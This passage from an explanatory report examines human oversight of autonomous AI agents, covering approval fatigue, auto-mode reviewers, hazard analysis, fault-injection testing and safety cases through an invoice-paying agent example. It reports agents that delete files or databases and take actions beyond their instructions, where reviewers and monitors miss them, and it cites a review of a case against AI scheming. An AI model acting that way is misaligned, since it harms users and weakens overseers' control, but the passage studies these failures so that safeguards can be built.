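*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes two imaginary guards for a coding agent. One asks the user five times and gets five careful answers. The other asks hundreds of times, and by the three-hundredth request the user approves a malicious action out of habit. The paper therefore treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource that should be used where it prevents the most harm.

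A value of 0.05 is plausible. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who used the coding agent in a test environment without knowing what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

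The testers had no projects of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than usual. Those who had answered 50 prompts may also have been quicker to click than the others from the start. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was about to replace manual approval with auto mode, in which a second model reviews each action. That model blocked 89% of the same commands.

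Auto mode missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those, or about 5%. If the company has a clerk check what its software has let through, it therefore shouldn't assume that the clerk will catch 60% of the remaining mistakes, because those may well be the hardest to see.

### Why reviewers stop noticing

Supervising automated systems was a problem long before language models existed. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge considers operators of industrial plants who no longer run the process themselves but have to watch the automatic controls and take over if something goes wrong. Experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. Bainbridge concludes that people can't monitor for rare faults, so an automatic alarm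 has to do it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Without practice, operators also lose the manual skills and the knowledge of the process that they need to judge a fault. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the state of the process, but someone called to a sudden fault has no time for that. Bainbridge also points out that companies install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working.

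The invoice clerk would be in a similar position after a year of overnight batches. Someone who sees only held payments will gradually forget what each supplier usually bills, and a new clerk will never learn it. One remedy Bainbridge suggests for plants is to let operators take manual control for a short period in each shift. The company could have the clerk process ten ordinary invoices a week by hand.

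Unlike Bainbridge's operator, a clerk with a queue of requests is busy, but wrong payments are still rare. If 0.5% of payments are wrong, the clerk approves about 200 for each one that should be refused, and approving becomes a habit.

Anthropic's data on real use are consistent with this. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% reported earlier in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* treats the 93% as an admission that human approval isn't working as a safety control. The approval rate alone can't establish that, because if 97% of the commands were harmless, a careful user would approve 97% of them. The 39% rejection rate for Claude Code's plans is more telling, although a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command.

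Evidence from outside the company supports this. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Reviewers who became more lenient also tended to comment less. The submissions didn't get smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. But the study had no direct measure of code quality, so it can't rule out that the agents improved and deserved more approvals.

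In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when they were in a hurry. A tool that treats repeated approval as trust, and widens the agent's permissions because of it, could therefore be responding to fatigue.

Sending people fewer requests may not be enough to make them pay attention again. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* compared ways of supervising the same scripted day of 18 actions, with 113 participants who had no software background. One group had to approve or reject every action. Another set rules beforehand to allow, forbid or ask about each type of action, and then saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18. The rate at which this second group blocked excessive actions was about 20 percentage points lower.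 Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then mostly approved the requests they received. They had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in their group.

The two groups' procedures differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fewer prompts. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to tire anyone. Still, choosing "ask" postpones a decision, and people may not make it any more carefully later. The company could settle more cases beforehand, for example by forbidding all payments to unconfirmed accounts.

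It should also measure q instead of assuming it. Once or twice a month, the harness could show the clerk a payment the company knows to be wrong, with the bank connection disabled. Even 20 trials would distinguish a clerk who catches 60% from one who catches 5%. Bainbridge warns that an artificially high failure rate makes operators distrust the system, so the trials should be rare and the clerk should know they exist.

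### How people supervise agents in practice

In Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, more experienced users gave the agent full automatic approval more often, but they also interrupted it more often. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions rose with experience from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops.

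Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, since someone who approves every step has little reason to interrupt. But experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The figures don't show how many interruptions came in time to prevent damage.

The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This suggests that its questions are somewhat connected to real uncertainty. Anthropic cautions that the agent may still ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

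Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. The 73% is an upper limit, because manual checks found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Human involvement appeared to be less common on the most complex tasks (67% of calls) than on the simplest (87%).

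Both percentages count tool calls, so an agent that edits files thousands of times affects them more than one that makes a few payments. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering. Some calls were probably part of simulations or security tests, and Anthropic couldn't see whether a customer reviewed the work afterwards. The reassuring 0.8% figure is therefore little help in judging the invoice agent, in which 100 of 500 steps are payments.

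Newer figures suggest that approving every action is becoming less common, at least in Claude Code. By August 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some time bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans that month, after many users had apparently given up on constant approval.

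### When several agents share one person

A clerk who answers questions from several agents also has to decide which to answer first, and each agent has to decide whether to ask or keep looking for the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this mathematically. In each period, an agent can search its records, do work that doesn't depend on the missing fact, or send a question to the shared person, who is only sometimes available.

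Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an email about the warehouse's phone order exists, and each search has a 60% chance of finding it if it does. The first search then has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 17% chance, and if that fails too, the third has an 8% chance. At some point, asking the clerk is better than searching again.

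An agent with plenty of other work may do best to ask early, because it can do that work while it waits for an answer. It can also keep searching after it asks, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. No method that ranks each agent's question separately is always optimal, because answering one question delays the answers to all the others. In 864 simulated cases, the researchers' proposed policy, which estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other, cost 18% to 31% less on average than common rules for when to ask.

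The model assumes that the person's answers are always right, so it accounts for delay but not for errors caused by fatigue. The invoice company can still use its procedure. When the agent comes across an unfamiliar bank account at 2:10 a.m., it can add a question to the morning's list and move on to the next invoice. If it later finds an order for the pallets in the warehouse's email, it can delete that question before the clerk arrives.

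### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that some agents should never run alone, because risks to people grow as they hand over control. They reviewed published descriptions of agents and listed the benefits and risks for values such as safety, privacy and accuracy. For some values, such as efficiency, more autonomy brought both new benefits and new risks, but they judged that it increased the risks to safety, security and privacy. They found no clear benefit of full autonomy that would justify these risks, and they recommend semi-autonomous systems that keep some human control.

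Mitchell and colleagues' main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared the warning systems and discovered the error. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that people should keep some control over highly capable autonomous AI, even if it could help with problems such as climate change and hunger.

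The argument depends on what counts as fully autonomous. Mitchell and colleagues define it as being able to write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", which is mainly about the range of actions open to an agent. Coding agents now routinely write and run new code, often with a user watching, and whether they exceed predefined constraints depends mostly on whether they run in a sandbox. The overnight invoice agent isn't fully autonomous by this definition, even though nobody supervises it, because it can only use a few fixed tools. Lassiter and Bent's claim that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation is also true only under some definitions.

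The paper is still right if read as a warning about unlimited code execution, as the script that deleted 48,000 live project files shows. But running the script in isolation would have prevented that loss, while having a person approve the command to run it probably would not have.

The missile example supports a narrower conclusion than the paper draws from it. The people involved had independent warning systems and time to consult them. A clerk who sees only the agent's summary has neither advantage. One successful intervention also can't show how often human control helps, since people have also overruled correct machines and approved wrong ones. The recommendation of semi-autonomy therefore depends on how well the remaining human control works, which a company has to measure.

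*A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) takes the milder position that full autonomy is premature for complex real-world work and that systems combining people and agents should come first. This argument can stop applying as agents improve, unlike the claim by Mitchell and colleagues that people should always keep some control.

### The case for more autonomy

Anthropic argued in a February study that people give agents less freedom than the agents could handle, and called this a "deployment overhang". Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was steady across model releases, which suggests that users were learning to trust abilities the models already had. Inside Anthropic, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while average human interventions per session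 fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

We would also expect these trends if the models, the product and the users all improved together, so they don't show how much unused ability was left. Anthropic also mentions METR's 50% time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but acknowledges that it isn't comparable with these working times.

The August data, which come from real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, are stronger evidence. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. People weren't assigned to these modes at random, so different users or tasks could explain part of the gap. Still, together with the experiment on dangerous commands, the result makes it hard to defend routine human approval as the safer choice for ordinary coding.

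The argument for auto mode is that it replaces a weak check with a stronger one, and a company could accept that argument without giving the agent any more freedom to do harm. Auto mode still makes mistakes: in an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, the automated reviewer missed 17%. Anthropic recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems. Its *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his coding but returns to approving each action when the work touches other teams.

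Anthropic also advises governments against requiring approval of every action, and suggests that they focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits from looser rules, but the evidence on q supports this particular advice. If a law required a person to approve each of the night's 500 steps, the person would probably click through them with little review.

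### When partial supervision is worse than none

Driving offers an argument against a compromise between human and automatic control. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a commentary on Bainbridge's paper, applies the half-hour limit on attention to drivers who are supposed to take over a self-driving car in an emergency. A driver who has had nothing to do for an hour is unlikely to be watching when the emergency comes. By Bainbridge's reasoning, that driver may also be out of practice and will need time to understand the situation. Yet the car's designers may have relied on the driver to handle what the software can't. A person who drives all the time would be safer, and so might a car that never needs a person to take over.

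A partly supervised system is harder to design than an unattended one. The builder can't count on the supervisor's response, so the system still has to do something safe by itself, as an unattended system would. The builder also has to design the alert, the information that comes with it, the handover and the supervisor's training.

The argument applies findings about attention in laboratories and industrial plants to driving, and confirming it would require crash rates at different levels of automation. It has some support from other work with AI. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 106 experiments in which teams of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

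How far it applies to agents depends on how quickly someone must act. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, and a supervisor watching the screen would have been as helpless as the inattentive driver. For failures this fast, Bainbridge advises building a reliable automatic response, or not building the plant if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. But an invoice can wait. If the harness holds a payment until morning, nobody has to take over suddenly, and the clerk can take ten minutes to look up the supplier. The company should therefore not have a clerk watch the batch live, but it can sensibly ask a clerk about a few payments already on hold.

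### What a request should contain

Many approval requests give people very little to judge by. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the approval prompts of existing products. Some ask only whether to allow the action. The most common kind shows the raw command on a single line, which a technical user may understand but others usually won't. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that uninformative prompts played a part in 31. A command to run a setup script may look routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Automatic approval played a part in 80 reports, including some of the 31 with uninformative prompts.

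More detail doesn't necessarily help people check an agent's work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, with 12 participants in each, on how people check an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, participants saw the full record of the agent's steps and found it long and repetitive. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six runs the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only half of the participants who saw those runs noticed.

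The second study compared three ways of summarising an agent's finished work. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants noticed in 39% of cases with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text linked to its sources, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each type of summary was tested on different tasks, so the differences may partly reflect how hard the tasks were. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. This is a reason to show the clerk what the agent assumed rather than a convincing account of how it worked.

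The third study tested an improved version of the list of requirements and assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. A clearer request may therefore save time without raising q, and could make a careless reviewer more confident in a wrong result.

*Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends that prompts show whether the user could undo the action. The table applies these findings to the misread German bill.

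| Part of the request | For the €184,000 payment |
|---|---|
| Effect of approving | The bank sends €184,000 at 9:00 a.m.; after that, the company can only ask for a refund |
| Reason for asking | The amount is more than ten times this supplier's previous highest bill |
| Original evidence | A picture of "1840,00" on the invoice, beside the agent's figure |
| Agent's assumption | The comma separates thousands |
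| What nobody has checked | The total, because the standing order doesn't give one |
| Choices | Pay, correct the amount, reject, or ask the supplier |
| If nobody answers | The payment stays on hold, and the request shows when the bill is due |

The harness should fill in as much of this as it can from the documents and its own log, because an agent that misread the invoice will probably also describe it wrongly. Letting the clerk correct the amount also helps, since participants in the first study wanted more options than accepting or rejecting the agent's proposal. Some also preferred to get several questions at once, so the company could send the clerk one list at eight o'clock, with the largest expected savings at the top.

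The clerk can't tell from the screen whether the three suppliers' new bank details are genuine, because a forged letter may look perfect. The clerk has to phone each supplier, and the request should give the number from the company's own files, not the one in the letter. If a call takes 15 minutes, asking costs €6 instead of €2. Asking is still worthwhile for any payment above about €120 if the call exposes nearly every fraud and one in 20 such changes is fraudulent.

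## Testing an autonomous agent and arguing that it is safe enough

The invoice company now has idempotency keys, spending caps, a stop control and a clerk who reviews held payments in the morning. Someone still has to decide whether the batch may run unattended, and to do that they need to know which accidents these measures should prevent, how well they work, and when the test results apply.

### Working back from a double payment

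Hazard analysis starts from a harm and works back to the actions that could cause it. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a four-step way to do this called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which is used in aviation and other high-risk fields. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, map who controls what, list the unsafe actions, and work out why each might happen.

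A loss can be anything that the people affected find unacceptable, such as paying a supplier twice. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under the worst conditions. Here, the hazard is that the bank has two valid payment requests for one bill. The analysis concentrates on the hazard because the company can control how many requests it sends, but not whether the supplier returns the extra money.

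The agent sends payment requests through the harness, and the bank returns replies and a ledger, which show the agent which invoices are still unpaid. If the agent is wrong about which invoices are unpaid, it can send a harmful request even though every component works. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose legs vibrate as they unfold during landing. The computer receives a touchdown signal while the craft is still in the air and switches off the thrusters, and the craft crashes.

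According to the handbook, an action can be unsafe in four ways, which the table applies to the double payment.

| How it is unsafe | Example | Conditions that produce it | Resulting requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | The harness doesn't record a payment that the bank has made | The harness crashes between paying and recording | Before each batch, the harness compares its log with the bank's ledger |
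| Taken when it shouldn't be | The agent pays a bill that the company has already paid | The supplier sent a reminder, or a clerk paid the bill by hand that afternoon | The harness blocks any bill that matches an earlier payment, including those made by hand |
| At the wrong time | The agent sends a new request while the first is still in progress | The bank's reply got lost, or the first request is in a queue | Every retry carries the original idempotency key |
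| Continued for too long | The harness keeps retrying after the bank has deleted the key | The bank keeps keys for 24 hours and has an outage over the weekend | Retries stop after 20 hours and a clerk takes over |

The handbook describes these four types as provably complete, but analysts still have to think of the conditions and can miss some. The clerk's manual payment and the deleted key have nothing to do with the model, so a test of the model alone wouldn't reveal them. The handbook also tells analysts to list an unsafe action even if a safeguard already exists, because it may fail.

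*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to an agent that resolves calendar clashes. In its example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to colleagues, even though there is no attacker and no tool is broken. A requirement to leave out private details would still depend on the model's interpretation, so the researchers turn it into a rule about which data may reach the email tool, which separate software enforces. In a formal model of the system, an automated checker quickly found leaks without such rules and none with them. The researchers have not yet tested the approach on a working agent.

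Doshi and colleagues start by asking what matters to each person affected. Suppliers value prompt payment, so the invoice company should list late payment as a loss too. Otherwise an agent that paid nobody would pass the analysis.

### The conditions for approval

Doshi and colleagues argue that agents with one narrow task are easier to secure, because it is hard to write precise safety requirements for an agent that might do anything. Approval should be narrow for the same reason. The company might approve the overnight batch only under these operating conditions:

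- Each invoice is in euros, from a supplier whose bank details haven't changed for 30 days.
- Each invoice is a file with readable text, not a scan or a photograph.
- The batch has no more than 100 invoices.
- The bank accepts idempotency keys.
- The model, instructions and harness are the versions that the company tested.
- A clerk has reviewed the previous batch.

The harness has to check these conditions, because the agent may process a photographed invoice in dollars like any other. An invoice that fails a condition goes to the clerk, and a missing review stops the whole batch. If 15 invoices a night fail and each takes five minutes, the clerk has 75 minutes of extra work. The company can widen the conditions later, for example once it has tested the agent on scans.

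### One success and many in a row

If an agent succeeds in 90% of its runs and the runs are independent, it has a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.9^8). Published scores often give the average success rate or pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For this agent, pass@8 is practically 100%. The relevant measure for payments is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, because a company can't pay eight times and keep the best result.

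The same 90% could come from an agent that always handles nine kinds of invoice correctly and always fails on the tenth. This agent is much easier to make safe, because the company can identify the tenth kind and leave it to the clerk. Testers have to run each test case several times to tell the two agents apart.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions form 136 families of four near-identical versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. But they averaged only 86% when a family counted as correct only if the model answered all four versions correctly four times each.

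Requiring 16 correct answers in a row magnifies small differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when all 16 tries had to be correct. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on all 16. If its errors had been spread randomly across questions, the second figure would have been about 70%, so it mostly failed the same few questions every time. Averaged over all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model always failed and half from questions it sometimes failed.

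Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so these rates don't apply to everyday work. The models also had no tools or harness. Two findings are still useful for testing the invoice agent. Among the 12 best models, most question families with any failure had failures on only one of the four versions. Testers should therefore try each invoice with small changes, such as another layout or a different currency format. Reading text in images was also one of the models' weaker skills, although people found it easy. This is a reason to leave scans out of the first approval.

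### What a clean record can show

Suppose the company runs 300 independent trials and sees no double payments. If the probability of a double payment in each trial is r, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − r)^n. For r = 1% and n = 300, this is just under 5%, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. In general, the 95% upper limit after n trials with no double payments is about 3/n.

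| Rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Double payments at that rate, with 100 invoices a night |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | One a night |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | One every 10 nights |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | One every 100 nights |

The agent could therefore run for three nights without an error and still make a double payment every night after that. If one double payment occurred during testing, the company would need about 475 trials instead of 300 to support the same 1% limit.

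The trials also have to resemble the real work and differ enough from one another. Running one German invoice 300 times would show almost nothing about how the agent handles invoices from other suppliers. A model that recognises a test may also behave more carefully than it would in real work, which weakens the evidence from that test.

Similar problems explain why METR doesn't publish time horizons for 99% reliability. In a January 2026 note, METR estimates that it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths, and says that a less varied set could miss the kind of task an agent fails at in real use. The share of tasks that are broken or wrongly marked would also have to be far below 1%. If it were 2%, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would come out as zero. The curve METR fits to the results also has only two parameters, so METR can't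 fit the most reliable end separately.

The invoice company's own tests could have the same fault. If a clerk typed the wrong expected amount for three of 300 test invoices, a perfect agent would appear to fail 1% of the time. Someone should therefore check every apparent failure against the original invoice before counting it as the agent's error.

### Injecting faults

Ordinary trials are a slow way to test for double payments, because the agent rarely has an opportunity to make one. If one payment request in 500 times out, there is a 55% chance that 300 ordinary trials won't include a single timeout. In fault injection, testers cause the fault on purpose. They connect the agent to a simulated bank and make a payment request time out in every trial.

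After 300 clean trials of this kind, the company can say with 95% confidence that a timeout leads to a double payment at most 1% of the time. Since only one request in 500 times out, timeouts cause at most one double payment in 50,000 invoices, or one in 500 nights. Establishing the same limit with ordinary trials would take 150,000 invoices. This method depends on knowing how often real timeouts happen, which the company can find in its payment logs, and on the simulated bank failing in the same ways as the real one.

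Testers can take the list of faults from the hazard analysis. They can drop the bank's reply, delay a request for two hours, deliver it twice, stop the harness after a payment is made but before it is recorded, or submit a reminder for a bill the company has already paid. They can also run each task with and without the fault, as UndoBench does.

Testers should also disable the safeguards one at a time. If they disable the limit on each payment, the nightly cap should still stop a run of wrong payments. If they disable the cap in the harness, payments should still fail once the bank account is empty. A safeguard that has never been triggered might not work, and a test with every safeguard on would not reveal this.

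Developers seem to leave part of this testing undone. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that do long tasks, cites a study of 439 agent applications and 39 frameworks for building them. In that study, over 70% of the testing effort went into tools and fixed workflows, less than 5% into the part where the model plans, and less than 1% into the prompts. Testing the tools most makes sense for preventing double payments, which depend largely on keys and records, but it is a poor way to find out whether an agent will match the pallets to the wrong order.

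### Running in parallel with a clerk

Simulated trials contain only the problems that testers thought of, so before the agent pays anyone, the company can have it process real invoices while a clerk pays them as usual. The agent proposes each payment but has no credential to send it, and the next day someone compares its proposals with what the clerk paid.

The clerk should finish before seeing the agent's answers, because a clerk who sees them first may just agree. Where the two differ, a third person should check both answers against the original invoice, since the clerk makes mistakes too. That person should also check a random sample of the invoices where the clerk and the agent agreed, because both may have misread the same one.

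Thirty nights would give 3,000 invoices. If the agent proposed no wrong payment among them, the company could estimate that the rate of such payments is below about 0.1%. The clerk was going to do this work anyway, so the test mainly adds model calls and the time spent comparing the agent's proposed payments with the clerk's. But parallel running can't test for double payments caused by timeouts, because the agent's requests never reach the bank. The company needs fault injection to test for those.

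### Increasing autonomy in stages

Once the agent starts paying, the company can limit the damage from anything the tests missed by giving it small payments first.

| Stage | What the agent may do | What would justify the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Pay through a simulated bank, with injected faults | Enough clean trials of each fault, and every safeguard works when the others are off |
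| Parallel running | Propose payments for real invoices | 3,000 invoices without a wrong proposal, and an explanation for every disagreement |
| Small payments | Pay invoices of up to €2,000 | 40 nights without a double payment, and faults no more common than the tests assumed |
| Whole batch | Pay every invoice within the operating conditions, with larger payments held for consent | Wider conditions need their own tests |

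The amount of evidence should depend on the money at risk. Suppose the company will accept an average loss of €30 a night from double payments, and that no supplier returns the money. The 75 smallest invoices are worth €30,000 a night, so at most 0.1% of that money may go out twice. If the risk doesn't depend on an invoice's size, 3,000 clean payments, or 40 nights' worth, would support this limit. For the whole batch, which is worth €150,000, the limit falls to 0.02%, and the company would need 15,000 clean payments, or 200 nights' worth at 75 a night.

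AI companies often replace a model sooner than that, and the company would then have to collect much of this evidence again. It therefore has to rely mainly on fault injection for rare events, and use the small payments to check the tests' assumptions, such as how often the bank times out. Evidence about safeguards outside the model lasts longer, because a new model doesn't change whether the bank recognises a repeated key.

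Before anyone is under pressure to keep the batch running, the company should decide which events would send the agent back to the previous stage. One double payment or one payment outside the operating conditions would be a reasonable trigger.

### Reviewing incidents

Suppose that after 12 nights of small payments, the bank's ledger contains two transfers of €640 for the same bill. According to the log, the supplier sent a reminder numbered "7731-R". The harness checked for an earlier payment under that number, found none, and let the second payment through.

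The company can correct the rule so that it also compares the order and the amount. In a proper review, the company then searches past payments for other reminders, adds this one to the test set, and adds the condition to the hazard analysis. It also asks why nobody thought of renumbered reminders, since the same gap may affect credit notes or corrected invoices.

The reviewers also have to decide how much of the earlier evidence still counts. One double payment in 900 puts the upper limit on the rate at about 0.5%. Declaring the problem fixed and counting only the other 899 payments would assume that the correction works and hasn't introduced a new fault. Repeating the fault tests with renumbered reminders would be a better basis for resuming the small payments.

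Near misses need a review too. If the payment limit stops a transfer of €184,000, no money is lost, but the agent has still misread an invoice and every earlier check has missed the mistake. A company that reviewed only its losses would not discover those weak checks until the limit also failed.

### Whether better models will make this unnecessary

All this work costs money, and models are improving quickly. In the earlier tests, the leading models repeated far fewer actions after a lost reply than weaker ones. A company could reasonably ask whether to wait a year for a better model instead of building safeguards.

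Chen and colleagues take the opposite view. They conclude that whether a system finishes a long task depends increasingly on the harness and less on the model, including how the harness catches failures and corrects mistakes before they spread. But their evidence is limited. The largest group of papers in their survey is about running agents and recovering from failures, which may only mean that harnesses are easier to study than models. They acknowledge this and say their collection lacks the controlled comparison that would settle the question.

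*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) makes such a comparison using published results from coding agents ("scaffold" is another word for harness). It divides the differences in ability between agents into parts due to the model, the harness, and how well the two fit together.

| Results analysed | Model | Harness | Fit between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 submissions | 53% | 38% | 9% |
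| SWE-bench Verified, 35 submissions in which models and harnesses overlap | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 submissions | 88% | 8% | 4% |

The first row is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one harness, so the data can't separate the model's effect from the harness's. The second row is more reliable but rests on just ten models and ten harnesses, and the harness's share could be from 2% to 39%. The submissions to SWE-bench Verified also date from 2023 to 2026, and three years of progress in models probably enlarges the model's share. Someone choosing among this year's models faces a narrower range.

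*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared five recent models in the same four harnesses. On 63 difficult command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 completed 57% in the OpenHands harness and 30% in the PI harness, while GPT-6 Astra completed 49% in OpenHands and 60% in PI. Which model did better therefore depended on the harness. Each task counted only once, so small gaps may be chance, but Claude Opus 5's drop of 27 percentage points probably isn't.

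Judging from the logs, this is probably because the models needed the harness to report failures in a usable form, even though they began almost all repairs themselves. PI's command tool had no default time limit, and in 34 runs the agent waited for a command that never finished and got no error message to respond to. OpenHands stops a run after repeated identical failures, and it ended 48 runs because Kimi K3 kept sending the same incomplete edit.

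Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, found that the harness and its fit with the model explained about a quarter of the variation in results on 107 medical tasks. They tested five open models, all smaller than the leading ones. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports larger effects for some 2025 models. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a set of software tasks in one harness and 34% in another.

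These results can all be true, because the shares attributed to the model and the harness depend on which ones a study compares. An old model does badly in any harness, but when models are similarly strong, a poor harness can easily determine how they rank. The studies that varied both show that a company can't test a model in one harness and assume the result will hold in another, which is why the invoice agent's approval names both. They don't support the claim that the harness now generally matters more than the model.

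They also measure how many tasks an agent completes, not how much damage it can do. In the earlier tests, the service's rules on keys affected double payments far more than the choice of model did. Even if a model never made a mistake, ruling out a rate of one double payment in 10,000 would take 30,000 error-free trials, unless safeguards outside the model supplied part of the evidence. METR's note adds that if a better agent needs half as many interventions, each may take more work, because the remaining failures will probably be more complex.

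The objection is right about some of the engineering. Voting on every step and reminding the model of its progress compensate for weaknesses that a new model may not have, and they can become a burden. GPT-6 Astra did best on the command-line tasks when it ran in PI, a harness with few features, and each task cost less than a quarter of what it cost in another harness. Wang, Zhao and Ding built a harness in which they could switch off one feature at a time. The invoice company could test its own aids this way whenever it changes models, and remove any that no longer improve the results. It should keep the caps and the keys, since they limit the damage when the model is wrong.

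### A safety case for the invoice agent

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes several types of claim, including claims that a system is safe only under certain constraints and claims based on what the system can do. The invoice agent needs the first type because any agent that can pay a supplier can also pay that supplier twice.

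Developers must not claim more than their evidence supports. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument about scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims of its own. The headline claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the argument covered only harm through scheming in one internal setting. The argument also treated the model as safe if it lacked either stealth or awareness of its situation. The reviewers objected that a model with only one of these could still do severe harm, so the developer would have to show that it lacked both.

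Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, work through a case for a fictional robotics company that wants to use a coding agent. The case's main claim includes a number and a time limit. Writing the justification led them to change the system as well as the document. They note that AI developers don't currently give customers a safety case for the model itself. Without one, the invoice company has to rely on its own tests and limits.

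The company's case for double payments could make this claim:

> For the next six months, under the approved operating conditions, the overnight batch will average fewer than one double payment per 100 nights and will never send more than €200,000 in one night.

The argument is that double payments can arise in three ways, that a safeguard outside the model blocks each of them, and that a separate bank account limits the loss if the safeguards fail. The hazard analysis and the incident reviews support the first claim, and the fault injection results in the table support the second. The frequencies come from the company's logs.

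| How a double payment could arise | How often the situation occurs | Share that leads to a double payment | Resulting double payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A payment request times out or reaches the bank twice | Once in 5 nights | At most 1% | At most one in 500 nights |
| The company receives a bill it has already paid | Once in 2 nights | At most 1% | At most one in 200 nights |
| The harness restarts during a payment | Once in 50 nights | At most 1% | At most one in 5,000 nights |

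Together, the three limits come to at most one double payment in about 139 nights, which supports the claim with some margin. For 95% confidence that all three hold together, the company needs about 410 clean trials of each situation instead of 300. The bank's confirmation that the account has no overdraft, and a test payment that exceeds the balance, support the €200,000 limit.

The case also depends on simplifications, such as treating the simulated bank as equivalent to the real one. Barrett and colleagues recommend listing these and asking whether each is true enough for the decision. The company could send the same harmless requests to both banks and compare the replies. The case does not cover forged bank details or misread amounts, which need their own claims and evidence.

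A defeater is a reason the argument might be wrong. *Defeater Cards* (2026) offers a template for recording each one, including which claim it affects, when it could arise, and how to detect it. The main defeaters for this case might be as follows.

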